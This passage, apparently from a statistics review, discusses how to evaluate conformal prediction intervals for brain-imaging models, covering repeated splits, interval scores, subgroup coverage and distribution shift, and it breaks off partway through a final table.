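Many papers split one data set at random 100 times and average the results. For calibrated intervals, the average coverage is then almost fixed in advance, because random splitting guarantees exchangeability. If no scores tie, the average coverage over all possible splits is exactly k/(n + 1), even for a model with leaky feature selection.

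Repeated splitting is still a good test of the code, and Angelopoulos and Bates present it as one. They recommend at least 100 splits and, if the calculation is slow, computing the scores once and reshuffling them. An average coverage clearly different from k/(n + 1) points to an error in the program or to ties among the scores.

Repeated splits reuse the same 329 people, so treating them as independent is a mistake. With 100 calibration and 229 test people, coverage on one split has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Dividing by √100 for 100 splits gives 0.36 points, which would be correct if each split used a fresh sample of 329 people. For raw limits, repeating the cross-validation averages out the variation from fold assignment, but the standard error for 229 volunteers stays at about 2 points.

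Treating results from overlapping splits as independent also makes small differences between methods look significant. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of models with identical expected performance and compared them with standard tests such as the paired t-test. At a 5% significance level, the tests found a difference in about 19% of cases after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and in 77% after 30 rounds. Of the 210 studies they reviewed, 97% had used tests of this kind. Their simulations compared accuracy, but interval widths and coverages from overlapping splits are also dependent.

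*GREEN*, a study of models for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, uses one such correction, by Nadeau and Bengio. An ordinary t-test on K splits multiplies the variance between splits by 1/K, while the corrected test multiplies it by 1/K plus the ratio of test to training people. With 100 splits and a fifth of the people in each test set, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.26. This makes the standard error 5.1 times as large and reduces a t-statistic of 5 to about 1. Zeng and colleagues caution that existing corrections rely on strong assumptions about how the folds correlate, and propose a modified form of cross-validation that estimates the correlation instead.

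With enough data, it is simpler to compare two finished sets of intervals person by person on one untouched test set. Different people's results are then independent.

### Coverage at many levels and on each side

A coverage curve plots measured coverage against the nominal level, for example in steps of 10% from 10% to 90%, then at 95% and 99%. The curve follows the diagonal if coverage is correct, and a curve below the diagonal means the intervals are too narrow.

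Checking coverage at only one level can be misleading. Suppose a model assumes a bell curve with the right standard deviation, but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. The 90% intervals cover 90.2% of people, almost exactly as intended. But the 50% intervals cover 61%, and the 99% intervals cover only 97.4%, which means the 99% intervals miss 2.6 times as many people as they should.

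*FAST-Brain* (2026), a model that forecasts brain activity, shows a milder version of this. On Human Connectome Project data, its 50%, 80% and 95% intervals covered 46.9%, 78.8% and 92.4% of the values. All three are within about 3 points of the target, but the 95% intervals missed 7.6% of the values, about 1.5 times the intended 5%. In a second data set, the 50% intervals covered slightly too much (52.4%) and the 95% intervals too little (93.0%).

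The points on a coverage curve all come from the same people, so ten points slightly below the diagonal are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If a conformal correction has adjusted every level separately, the curve for a test set from the same collection should follow the diagonal closely, so the curve is more useful for checking uncorrected limits or for people from a different collection.

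Coverage also counts misses below and above the interval together. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, require a calibrated interval with equal tails to miss a share of α/2 on each side, which is 5% for a 90% interval. A 90% interval with 1% of people below it and 9% above has the right coverage but fails this requirement.

Counting the misses on each side separately can also make a problem easier to detect. In Palma and colleagues' study, about 9% of the volunteers were older than the upper limit of their interval. The intended share was 5%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the excess is almost three standard errors. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the overall coverage, which was two standard errors too low.

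Sometimes an error in one limit of the interval does much more harm than an error in the other. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (2026) predicts age from CT scans of the collarbone and uses the lower limit as a person's minimum age. A lower limit above 18 for a 17-year-old could lead a court to treat a child as an adult, while an upper limit that is too low does no comparable harm. At 90% coverage, 1 of 38 minors had a lower limit above 18. That is encouraging, but with so few minors the true rate could be as high as 14%.

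### The interval score

Methods rarely have exactly equal coverage, so their widths are hard to compare directly. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines coverage and width. For limits L and U and a true value y, it is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the nearer limit, if y is outside).

Lower scores are better. With α = 0.10, an interval of 60 to 70 years for a 73-year-old is 10 years wide and misses the true age by 3 years, so its score is 10 + 20 × 3 = 70. An interval of 55 to 75 would score 20. For a 68-year-old, the narrower interval would have the better score, 10 compared with 20.

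The score is the sum of the pinball losses of the two limits, multiplied by 2/α, so the correct quantiles give the lowest average score. In the example, the loss is 0.05 × 13 = 0.65 for the lower limit and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 for the upper. These add up to 3.5, and the score is 20 × 3.5 = 70.

The interval score can also detect when a method narrows its intervals by covering some people too often and others too rarely. Suppose errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 years in half of the people and 6 years in the other half. Intervals with 90% coverage in both halves have an average width of 13.2 years. A second method can reduce this to 12.5 years by covering 96% of the people in the low-error half and 84% in the high-error half. Overall coverage is still 90%, so a table of coverage and width would favour the second method. The interval score correctly favours the first,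 with an average of 16.5 against 17.2 for the second. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues more generally that coverage and length together are not enough to judge intervals.

In small samples, the score is sensitive to a few people who fall far outside their intervals. One person who is 15 years outside a 90% interval adds 300 to the total, which raises the average over 229 people by 1.3. When two methods differ, it is worth checking whether a few such people, perhaps with badly processed scans, explain the difference.

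### Width compared with an interval that ignores the scan

A model that learns nothing from the scans predicts the median age for everyone, as de Lange and colleagues explain. The matching interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the training ages for everyone. It has about 90% coverage and needs no scans, so a scan-based interval is useful only to the extent that it improves on this baseline.

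The correlation r between predicted and true age shows roughly how much the scans improve the predictions. After the best linear fit of true age to predicted age, the spread of the errors is √(1 − r²) times the original spread of ages. Palma and colleagues found r = 0.48, which gives a factor of 0.88, so the scans cut the spread of the errors by only about 12%. The table compares this with the two data sets of de Lange and colleagues. The widths are approximate and assume normal distributions, and the spread of ages for Palma and colleagues is inferred from their errors.

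| Participants | Standard deviation of age | r | 90% width without scan | 90% width with scan | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palma and colleagues, healthy volunteers | about 5 years | 0.48 | 16 years | 14 years | 12% |
| UK Biobank | 7.5 years | 0.73 | 25 years | 17 years | 32% |
| Cam-CAN | 18.4 years | 0.87 | 61 years | 30 years | 51% |

The intervals are narrowest where the scan contributes least. Most of the difference between an interval 14 years wide and one 30 years wide comes from the participants' ages, so the narrower interval is not necessarily better.

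For other targets, the comparison should include whatever information is available without a scan. Cognitive scores depend on age and education, so a fair comparison is a quantile regression on those two variables. For a later hippocampal volume, a fair comparison is an interval based on the person's age and their volume at the first visit. If the comparison interval is as narrow as the imaging model's at the same coverage, the imaging model does not improve the interval.

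Allen and colleagues build this comparison into the interval score by writing the average score as uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration. Uncertainty is the score of the best interval that is the same for everyone. Discrimination is how much the intervals would improve on that score if their limits were the correct quantiles for the people who receive them. Miscalibration is how much of this improvement is lost because the limits are wrong. For ages with a standard deviation of 5 years, the uncertainty is 20.6, and a correlation of 0.48 allows a discrimination of about 2.5. If the actual intervals score 19.0, their miscalibration is 0.9, so errors in the limits lose more than a third of the improvement that the scans made possible.

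Few people receive exactly the same interval, so the last two terms are hard to estimate directly. Allen and colleagues solve this by assuming that people with higher predicted limits also have higher true quantiles.

### What a paper should report

- The number of people, not scans, in the training, calibration and test sets, and where repeat scans and relatives went.
- Every step that used data from outside the training set, including harmonization.
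- What counts as covered: one value, all of a person's visits, or a share of the voxels.
- Coverage with its standard error, at several nominal levels, and the misses below and above separately.
- The mean and spread of the widths in the units of the target, and the average interval score.
- The same figures for an interval that ignores the scan, on the same people.
- For repeated splits, the number of different people behind the average.
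- Coverage in relevant subgroups, and whether the test people came from the same sites and scanners as the calibration people.

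## Coverage by age, diagnosis and other subgroups

Intervals with 90% coverage overall can miss far more than 10% of the people in a particular group. A guarantee of 90% coverage for every possible scan would prevent this, but no useful method can provide one.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every scan

Suppose a method has this guarantee, and a second population differs from the real one only among people whose scans are almost identical to a particular scan x. These people make up a millionth of the population, and their true values vary enormously. A sample of 1,000 people has only a 0.1% chance of including any of them, so both populations nearly always produce the same data and the same interval at x. That interval has to be extremely wide to cover 90% of people with scans like x in the second population, so it will be just as wide in the real one.

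Vovk (2012) proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that when features vary continuously, a method that guarantees 90% coverage at every combination of feature values, whatever the data distribution, must return an infinitely long interval for almost every scan at least 90% of the time. Limiting ages to between 0 and 100 hardly helps, because the same argument then gives an average width of at least 90 years.

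A good method can still come close to 90% coverage for all scans if outcomes change smoothly with the scan features. But the conformal guarantee does not rely on such assumptions about the data.

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered the weaker aim of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Ordinary 99% intervals achieve this because they miss only 1% of the population. Even if all the misses fall in one group that makes up 10% of the population, 90% of that group is still covered. With normally distributed errors, these intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

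Coverage in every group is so hard to achieve because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of people that nobody would think to define. Coverage is achievable for a short list of groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25. But when the data have more than twice as many features as people, requiring coverage among the neighbours of every possible scan is as hard as requiring it for every group of the same size. Brain images with 2 million voxels are far above that threshold.

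### Correct intervals that miss the oldest and youngest

Age is an obvious way to group people in a brain-age study, but it is also the value that the model predicts. Vovk distinguishes coverage among people with given features from coverage among people with a given true value, which here is age. Intervals can have exactly the intended coverage for people with any given features and still have the wrong coverage for people of a given age.

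Suppose predicted ages are normally distributed with a mean of 50 years and a variance of 200, and true ages differ from the predictions by independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 years. The 90% interval is then the prediction ± 8.2 years, and it has 90% coverage at every predicted age. For example, 90% of people with a predicted age of 70 have a true age between 61.8 and 78.2.

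True ages have a variance of 200 + 25 = 225, so the average prediction for people who are actually 80 is 50 + (200/225) × 30 = 76.7 years, which is 3.3 years too low. Their predictions vary around this average with a standard deviation of √(200 × 25/225) = 4.7 years. The interval contains 80 when the prediction is between 71.8 and 88.2, which happens for 84% of 80-year-olds. At age 50, the average error is zero and coverage is 92%.

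At age 80, nearly all the intervals that miss are too low. The upper limit is below 80 for 15% of people this age, and the lower limit is above 80 for fewer than 1%. At age 20 the pattern reverses, so 15% of healthy 20-year-olds would seem to have unusually old brains.

The problem is worse for less accurate models. The table shows the coverage of intervals that are exactly right for every scan, assuming normal distributions. The correlations between predicted and actual age come from de Lange and colleagues' UK Biobank analysis and from Palma and colleagues' study.

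| Model | Correlation | Coverage at the average age | One standard deviation from average | Two standard deviations from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.94 | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| UK Biobank | 0.73 | 98% | 91% | 65% |
| Palma and colleagues' volunteers | 0.48 | over 99% | 95% | 41% |

Overall coverage is 90% in each row.

#### Why predictions shrink, and what correction does

Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, show that predictions pulled towards the mean can have a smaller mean squared error than unbiased ones, so training a model to minimize this error encourages the bias. In their simulations, the bias appeared in all four standard methods they tested, including LASSO regression and random forests. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* reports the same pattern in age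 estimates from collarbone scans, where overestimating the ages of young people is the dangerous error.

*A review of artificial intelligence-based brain age estimation* reports that most brain-age studies apply a linear correction after fitting the model. In *Brain Age Estimation on T2‐FLAIR Scans for Application to Multiple Sclerosis*, the correlation between actual age and the brain-age gap was −0.34 for one type of scan. Correction reduced it to −0.08 and raised the mean absolute error only from 2.84 to 2.91 years.

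One common correction stretches the predictions away from the mean until they match the true ages on average. In the example, it multiplies each prediction's distance from 50 by 225/200. A margin of 8.7 years then gives 90% coverage at every true age, but coverage is now too low for people with extreme predictions. For example, someone with an original prediction of 80 now gets an interval of 75.0 to 92.5, although people with such scans are still 80 on average. Coverage among them falls from 90% to 83%.

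The more useful kind of coverage depends on what the user already knows. A clinician predicting a patient's hippocampal volume in two years has the scan but not the outcome, so they should aim for coverage given the scan, and the pull towards the mean does no harm. A brain-age researcher already knows the person's age and wants to know whether the brain is unusual for it, so coverage at that age matters more.

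Lee and Chen instead change the training by requiring the average prediction to equal the average true value, separately for people below and above the overall mean. In one simulation, this reduced LASSO's average error in the top quarter of true values from −0.58 to −0.09. The root mean square error rose from 0.56 to 0.68, so intervals around these predictions would need to be wider.

### Calibrating each group separately

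The simplest way to get the right coverage in a few chosen groups is to run the conformal procedure separately in each one. The researcher sorts the calibration people into groups that don't overlap, computes a correction for each group, and gives a new person the correction for their group. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Coverage is at least 90% in every group because the new person is exchangeable with the calibration people in the same group.

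Suppose 90% of a population is cognitively normal, with prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 4 years, and 10% has Alzheimer's disease, with a standard deviation of 7 years. Calibrating the two groups together gives everyone a margin of about 7.1 years, which covers 92% of the first group but only 69% of the second. Calibrating them separately gives margins of 6.6 and 11.5 years, and both groups have 90% coverage.

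Calibrating each group separately is unreliable when the groups are small. A group needs at least nine people in the calibration set for a finite 90% interval. Even with 20, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across calibration samples and a 7% chance of being below 80%. Combining attributes soon leads to groups of this size. Two sexes, three diagnoses, three genetic risk levels and four age bands make 72 groups, which would average only 14 people each in a calibration set of 1,000.

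Tassopoulou and colleagues calibrated their bands separately by sex, race, diagnosis, education or genetic risk, and reached 90% coverage in groups where a single correction for all groups had often given less than 90%.

Age bands need an extra step when age is the target, because the new person's band is unknown. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a solution for categories that also works for age bands. The researcher tests every possible age against the calibration people in that age's band and keeps the ages that pass. If the correction is 7 years for ages below 75 and 9.5 years for ages from 75 upwards, a predicted age of 76 gives an interval of 69 to 85.5. A predicted age of 67 gives two separate ranges, 60 to 74 and 75 to 76.5. Filling the gap between them cannot lower coverage.

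### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

Zhong and colleagues checked subgroup coverage in two studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, ADNI (400 people, 26 biomarkers) and OASIS-3 (658 people, 7 biomarkers). They used a latent ODE, which models change in continuous time, and a joint flow, which learns the joint distribution of the biomarkers. Both models used data from one visit to forecast biomarkers 12, 24 and 48 months later. A follow-up visit counted as covered only if all its biomarkers were inside their prediction bands.

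They examined nine attributes: sex, age, education, race, diagnosis, two measures of APOE4 (a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease), and two measures of severity. The severity measures were CDR-SB, a dementia rating on which higher is worse, and MMSE, a cognitive test on which lower is worse. Before looking at coverage, they chose one group for each attribute, usually the one at highest risk. OASIS-3 had no separate diagnosis attribute, so the two studies gave 17 combinations of study and attribute. Each was tested with two forecasters at two nominal levels (90% and 95%), for a total of 68 combinations.

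#### Two causes of low coverage

The first cause is small groups. When a group has too few calibration scores for a finite band, Zhong and colleagues use the largest score instead of an infinite band. With n scores, this gives coverage of n/(n + 1), which is 50% with one, 67% with two and 83% with five. Measured coverage followed the formula closely.

The second cause is that a group has more large errors than the rest of the population, as in the example with Alzheimer's disease above. A single correction is then too small for that group, and more calibration data does not help. For a group that makes up a share π of the population, the shortfall in coverage is at most α(1 − π)/π. For a 90% band, this maximum is 10 percentage points if the group is half of the population and 2.5 points if it is four fifths.

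A 95% band needs at least 19 scores, so it is harder to use in small groups than a 90% band. However, large errors are more of a problem for 90% bands because their common margin is narrower.

#### The repair

Zhong and colleagues combine three steps:

1. Calibrate each group separately, so that groups with larger errors get wider bands.
2. Pool the scores from all the other folds of a ten-fold cross-validation, as CV+ does. This raised the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast horizon from about 17 to 78.
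3. Never let a group's correction fall below the one for the whole population.

The table shows some results for the joint flow with 90% bands on ADNI. Width is relative to that of a population-wide band calibrated on the pooled scores.

| Group | Test visits | Coverage, population-wide bands | Coverage, group bands | Coverage after repair | Width after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.910 | 1.0 |
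| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.932 | 1.4 |
| Non-white | 81 | 0.951 | 0.815 | 0.951 | 1.0 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 55 | 0.891 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 1.2 |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 0.867 | 0.556 | 0.911 | 1.6 |
| MMSE below 24 | 45 | 0.889 | 0.711 | 0.889 | 1.6 |
| CDR-SB above 4 | 40 | 0.825 | 0.775 | 0.900 | 2.1 |

For people with severe impairment (CDR-SB above 4), the repair raised coverage from 0.825 to 0.900 but made the intervals about twice as wide. Pooling the scores without separating the groups lowered coverage for these people to 0.750, which supports the claim that more data alone doesn't help a group with large errors.

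Coverage was lowest for people in two high-risk groups at once. Among APOE4 carriers with a CDR-SB above 4, population-wide bands covered 14 of 22 visits (64%). Calibrating by APOE4 status alone raised this to 16 visits, and the full repair raised it to 19 (86%). Even after pooling, this group had only about 12 calibration visits.

### Testing the audit's figures

According to the abstract, population-wide bands covered too few visits in 57 of the 68 combinations. The body of the paper attributes the 57 failures to "a standard recipe" and gives separate failure rates of 44% for population-wide bands and 71% for group bands, or about 30 and 48 of the 68 combinations. So 57 is probably the number of combinations in which at least one of the two methods failed.

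Even the 44% is weak evidence. Zhong and colleagues count a group as under-covered if its coverage is more than one percentage point below nominal. In a group of 45 visits, 90% coverage would be 40.5 visits, so a group with 40 covered counts as under-covered. Even if every visit had exactly a 90% chance of being covered, independently of the others, a group of this size would be counted as under-covered 47% of the time. This happens by chance less often in large groups, but still quite frequently.

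The result for severe impairment is also uncertain. The intervals covered 33 of 40 visits, and they would cover 33 or fewer about 10% of the time if true coverage were 90%. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests because some visits belong to the same person. The repair covered three more visits.

The average shortfall is better evidence. With population-wide bands, coverage in clinical-risk groups fell short by 6.1 points on average (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9), while demographic groups had no average shortfall. But the same patient can have Alzheimer's disease, a high CDR-SB and a low MMSE, so the clinical groups overlap and the confidence interval is probably too narrow. The shortfall also varied widely around the average. For the joint flow on ADNI, the five clinical groups fell short by a mean of only 2.8 points at the 90% level.

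Coverage can also be too low in some demographic groups. In OASIS-3, the joint flow's 90% bands covered 84.8% of 145 visits by people aged 80 or over and 85.8% of 226 visits by people with at most 12 years of education. Both figures are about two standard errors below 90%. The average difference from 90% across demographic groups is zero because groups with high coverage offset these two, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

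The group bands did poorly partly because infinite bands were replaced with finite ones based on the largest score. Coverage of 0.556 for people with two copies of APOE4 is what the formula predicts for one or two calibration scores. The standard procedure would have returned infinite bands for such groups. Infinite bands are useless to a clinician, but they show that there is too little data, which a finite band with 56% coverage does not.

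The repaired coverage is limited evidence that the correction works, because each visit is tested once and also helps to calibrate the bands for the other nine folds. For a group with its own correction, the threshold is therefore close to the 90th percentile of the same scores it is tested on, which makes coverage close to 90% almost inevitable. In the most severe groups, the bands covered 36 of 40 visits, 40 of 45 and 50 of 55. A convincing test would need people who were not used in calibration. As with CV+, the theoretical guarantee is also weaker than with a separate calibration set.

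The audit is still good reason to expect low coverage where errors are large, which also follows from the theory. It doesn't establish how far coverage falls short in any one clinical group, or that the repair would correct this for new patients.

### Groups that overlap

A woman of 80 with Alzheimer's disease belongs to at least three groups, but Mondrian calibration can use only one grouping at a time. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) fit a single formula for the margin that uses all of a person's groups. When predicting a later hippocampal volume, the margin might be 300 mm³ for everyone, plus 20 for women, 60 for people over 75 and 120 for people with Alzheimer's disease. The 80-year-old woman would then get a margin of 500 mm³, and a healthy man of 60 would get 300 mm³.

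The method estimates these amounts by quantile regression on the nonconformity scores. At the minimum of the pinball loss, changing the amount for Alzheimer's disease cannot reduce the loss. As with an ordinary quantile, about 10% of people in that group therefore have scores above their correction. The same is true of every other group in the regression.

The regression also has to include the new person, for the same reason that the ordinary procedure uses n + 1 instead of n. Their true value is unknown, so the method tries each possible value and keeps those whose score is no larger than the fitted correction. An earlier method by Jung and colleagues is the same except that it leaves the new person out. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, its intervals covered noticeably too few people when there were 5 or 10 groups per 100 calibration people.

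The guaranteed coverage in each group G is at least 1 − α. If the scores are continuous, it is also at most

1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n + 1) P(G)),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups and P(G) is the group's share of the population. With four groups and 1,000 calibration people, coverage is between 90% and 94% for a group that makes up 10% of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper bound is above 100%, so the intervals could be much too wide. The guarantee also applies only to the listed groups. Women with Alzheimer's disease have guaranteed coverage only if the researcher adds them as a group of their own.

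Zhong and colleagues compared the method of Gibbs and colleagues with their own repair. Coverage differed by 0.01 on average, but the Gibbs bands were wider in clinical-risk groups. For 95% bands with the joint flow, the median relative width was 1.68 for the Gibbs method and 1.42 for the repair. For 90% bands with the latent ODE, the widths were 2.35 and 1.48, though part of the extra width produced higher coverage (0.915 against 0.898). The widths were similar in demographic groups.

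This comparison used one attribute at a time, so the groups did not overlap and the regression separates into one calculation per group, which is the same as Mondrian calibration. The difference in width therefore probably comes from details such as how each method treats very small groups. The comparison doesn't test the method's main advantage, its ability to handle overlapping groups.

### Weighting calibration people by similarity

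Localized methods give more weight to people in the calibration set whose features are close to the new person's, so they need no list of groups. Guan developed this approach in *Localized Conformal Prediction* (2021). The simplest version weights everyone within a chosen distance equally and ignores the rest. If 30 calibration people are close enough, the correction for a 90% interval is the 28th smallest of their scores, but if only eight are, the interval is infinite.

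This simple version does not guarantee coverage, even on average over the population. The neighbourhood is centred on the new person, so that person is no longer exchangeable with the calibration people. Hore and Barber (2023) explain in *Conformal prediction with local weights* that average coverage can be far above or below the target. Guan's full method restores the guarantee of average coverage by adjusting the quantile level.

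Hore and Barber's method picks a random point near the new person and gives more weight to calibration people closer to that point. It guarantees average coverage and gives approximate guarantees for neighbourhoods that are not too small, but two runs on the same scan can give different intervals because the point is random.

Distance is hard to define for brain images, because with so many voxels nearly all scans are about equally far apart. Han, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Split Localized Conformal Prediction*, measure distance in the second-to-last layer of the prediction network, where people with similar features should be close together. They estimate a local error quantile from the training data, then correct it on a separate calibration set. The correction guarantees average coverage, but coverage for each set of features becomes correct only as the amount of data grows without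 limit. One of their applications was predicting age from face photographs in different subgroups.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists group calibration and the approach of Gibbs and colleagues among the partial ways around the impossibility result. Researchers who use any of these methods still need to measure coverage in the groups that matter.

### Checking subgroups on test data

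At 90% coverage, a group needs about 144 test people for its measured coverage to have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a shortfall of 5 points is just detectable at two standard errors. Researchers should also choose the groups before seeing the results. If 20 separate groups all have a true coverage of exactly 90%, there is still about a 37% chance that at least one will appear two or more standard errors too low.

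A researcher can look for problems outside the chosen groups by training a second model to predict from the scan features whether a person's interval contains the true value. If this model predicts better on new people than a constant guess of 90%, coverage varies with the features. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares several measures of this variation and provides an open-source package, covmetrics, to compute them.

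## How a new scanner, site or population breaks coverage

Calibrating by group or by similarity can even out coverage within a population, but it still assumes that new people are exchangeable with the calibration people they are compared with. This is rarely true when a hospital adopts a published model, because its patients, scanner and tests all differ somewhat from those in the calibration data. Statisticians call any such difference distribution shift.

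### What can change

The effect on the base model's errors depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example | Errors of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of scans | A memory clinic sees more people with a small hippocampus | Unchanged among people with the same scan |
| The mix of ages, in a brain-age study | The new participants are older | Unchanged among people of the same age |
| The measurement | A different field strength, scanning sequence or software version | Biased, more variable or both |
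| The relation between brain and target | A disease, or a new version of a cognitive test | Biased, more variable or both |

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, here the mix of scans, that leaves the distribution of the target for any given input the same (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026). Coverage can still fall if scans with large errors become more common. In the earlier example, a single margin covered 92% of cognitively normal people and 69% of people with Alzheimer's disease. At a clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same margin would cover about 81%.

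A shift in the population can also raise coverage. In a simulation from *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the target varied more at high values of the input, and the test cases had lower inputs than the calibration cases. The 90% intervals covered 94.6% of the test cases, with a margin of 2.51 when 2.13 would have been enough for 90% coverage.

Brain age works differently because age affects the scan, not the other way round. If a new site has older participants but the same scanner, people of any given age will have the same kinds of scans as before. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) studies this kind of shift. Coverage at each age stays the same, but overall coverage depends on the mix of ages. In the earlier example based on UK Biobank, correct intervals covered only 65% of people two standard deviations from the average age. A clinic that saw only people that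 old would get the same coverage, even if they were all healthy.

Coverage can fail when the relation between brain and target changes, even if the scans stay the same. Suppose a model's errors in predicting a memory score have a standard deviation of 3 points, so its 90% intervals are ±4.9 points. If the clinic switches to a version of the test on which everyone scores 2 points higher, coverage falls to about 83%.

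A disease that makes brains look older also lowers the coverage of brain-age intervals. Low coverage among patients is then the finding researchers are looking for, provided that the intervals still cover 90% of healthy people at the same site.

### How much coverage a bias or extra noise costs

Suppose a brain-age model has normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 years, so its 90% intervals are ±6.6 years. If a new scanner makes every brain look 4 years older, the mean error becomes 4 years. The interval still contains the true age only when the error is between −6.6 and 6.6 years. Those limits are now 2.65 standard deviations below the mean error and 0.65 above it, so coverage falls from 90% to about 74%.

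If the scanner instead adds noise that raises the standard deviation to 6 years, coverage is about 73%. With both problems, it is about 63%.

The bias and the noise reduce coverage by almost the same amount here, but they lead to different mistakes. With the bias, 26% of healthy people seem to have an unusually old brain and fewer than 1% an unusually young one. With the noise, about 14% seem to have an unusually old brain and about 14% an unusually young one.

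Small biases do little harm, and large ones do a lot:

| Bias added by the scanner | Coverage of ±6.6-year intervals |
|---|---|
| none | 90% |
| 1 year | 89% |
| 2 years | 86% |
| 4 years | 74% |
| 8 years | 36% |

The same bias reduces coverage more when the model is more accurate. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 years, the intervals would be ±3.3 years, and a bias of 4 years would reduce coverage to 36%.

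Biases of this size do occur. *Contributing factors to advanced brain aging in depression and anxiety disorders* applied a public brain-age model from the ENIGMA consortium to a Dutch study. The model overestimated the ages of healthy volunteers by 8.2 years on average, with a standard deviation of 7.3 years. Even intervals with the right width for that spread (±12 years) would have covered only about 70% of the volunteers. The likely cause was that the cortex measured thinner in these scans than in the training scans, and the model predicts older ages for thinner cortex.

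### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage conformal prediction can lose, whatever the shift. The limit depends on how much the joint distribution of the nonconformity scores changes when the newcomer and one calibration person swap places in the data. If everyone is exchangeable, the distribution stays the same. Otherwise, the total variation distance measures the change. This distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

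The coverage lost is at most the average of these distances over the calibration people (strictly, their sum divided by n + 1):

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σᵢ d_TV(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)).

Here Z is the data from the n calibration people and the newcomer, Zⁱ is the same data with the newcomer and person i swapped, R turns the data into scores, and d_TV is the total variation distance.

For independent people, each distance is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between one calibration person's score distribution and the new person's. For the scanner with a 4-year bias, d is 0.207 when the score is the absolute error. The bound is then 0.371, which guarantees only 53% coverage, while the true coverage is 74%. The bound is loose partly because it must hold for every kind of shift.

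The bound is also hard to evaluate. Estimating d requires the scores of people at the new site, and therefore their true values. A researcher who has enough of those can measure coverage directly. Another version of the bound needs no model because it uses the distance between the raw data instead of the scores. But images from two scanners are often so easy to tell apart that this distance is close to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Barber and colleagues point out that the raw data can differ greatly even when the change affects only features that the model ignores.

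Barber and colleagues also prove a matching upper limit, so a mild shift can cause only mild overcoverage or undercoverage, but predicting which one requires further assumptions. They leave open whether one could tell from a data set if a method's coverage is likely to hold.

### Errors on new scanners and cohorts

Jirsaraie, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models*, tested two published models on young people in a study that replaced its Siemens Trio scanner with a Siemens Prisma. The mean absolute error of DeepBrainNet, a neural network that reads slices of the scan, rose from 4.0 to 22.9 years. The other model, which uses decision trees on regional measurements such as cortical thickness, had its error rise from 3.4 to 8.8 years.

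The participants were also older by then, with an average age of 17.4 instead of 11.6, but this explains only a small part of the network's failure. At age 17.4, the straight line fitted to its predictions on the old scanner implies a bias of about 6 years, while the line for the new scanner implies a bias of about 23 years, which gives a predicted age of about 40.

The scanner model alone is not enough to predict the error, either. In another study that used a Prisma with different settings, the decision trees had an error of 2.8 years, while the network had an error of 21.7 years.

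*Bias and Generalizability of Brain Age Prediction Models* (Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce, 2026) tested four public models on 1,634 people from four data sets, including patients with Alzheimer's disease and Long COVID. The mean absolute error was 3.7 and 3.9 years for BrainAgeNeXt and Pyment, two networks that take the whole 3D scan as input, and between 6.2 and 12.4 years for DeepBrainNet and the ENIGMA model. The average brain-age gap differed between data sets largely because their age distributions differed. Low coverage at a new site can therefore result from a different age distribution as well as from a different scanner.

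*Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (2026) trained several networks and compared them on outside cohorts. The most robust had an error of 2.66 years on held-out UK Biobank participants and 4.98 to 5.81 years on the outside cohorts.

Before using three published models, *Longitudinal brain-age predictions comprising long-duration spaceflight missions* tested them on its own scans of astronauts, cosmonauts and volunteers. All three did worse than in their original publications, and the researchers dropped one whose error rose from 2.67 to 11.1 years.

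Models that predict cognitive decline also lose accuracy when tested on a different study. Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026), in *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, predicted the yearly change in two clinical scores, CDR-SB and MMSE, for 1,237 people in ADNI and 662 in OASIS-3. The models explained 33% to 42% of the variance when tested within the study they were trained on, and 18% to 35% when tested on the other study. Differences in the distribution of the scores were probably not the main cause of the drop.

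All of these studies reported the errors of point predictions, not the coverage of intervals. From those errors, the table roughly estimates the coverage that 90% intervals calibrated on the original data would have on the new data. The estimates assume that the errors are normally distributed and unbiased, and that the intervals don't widen on the new data.

| Model | Original error | Error on new data | Estimated coverage |
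|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust network, UK Biobank to outside cohorts | 2.66 years | 4.98 to 5.81 years | 55% to 62% |
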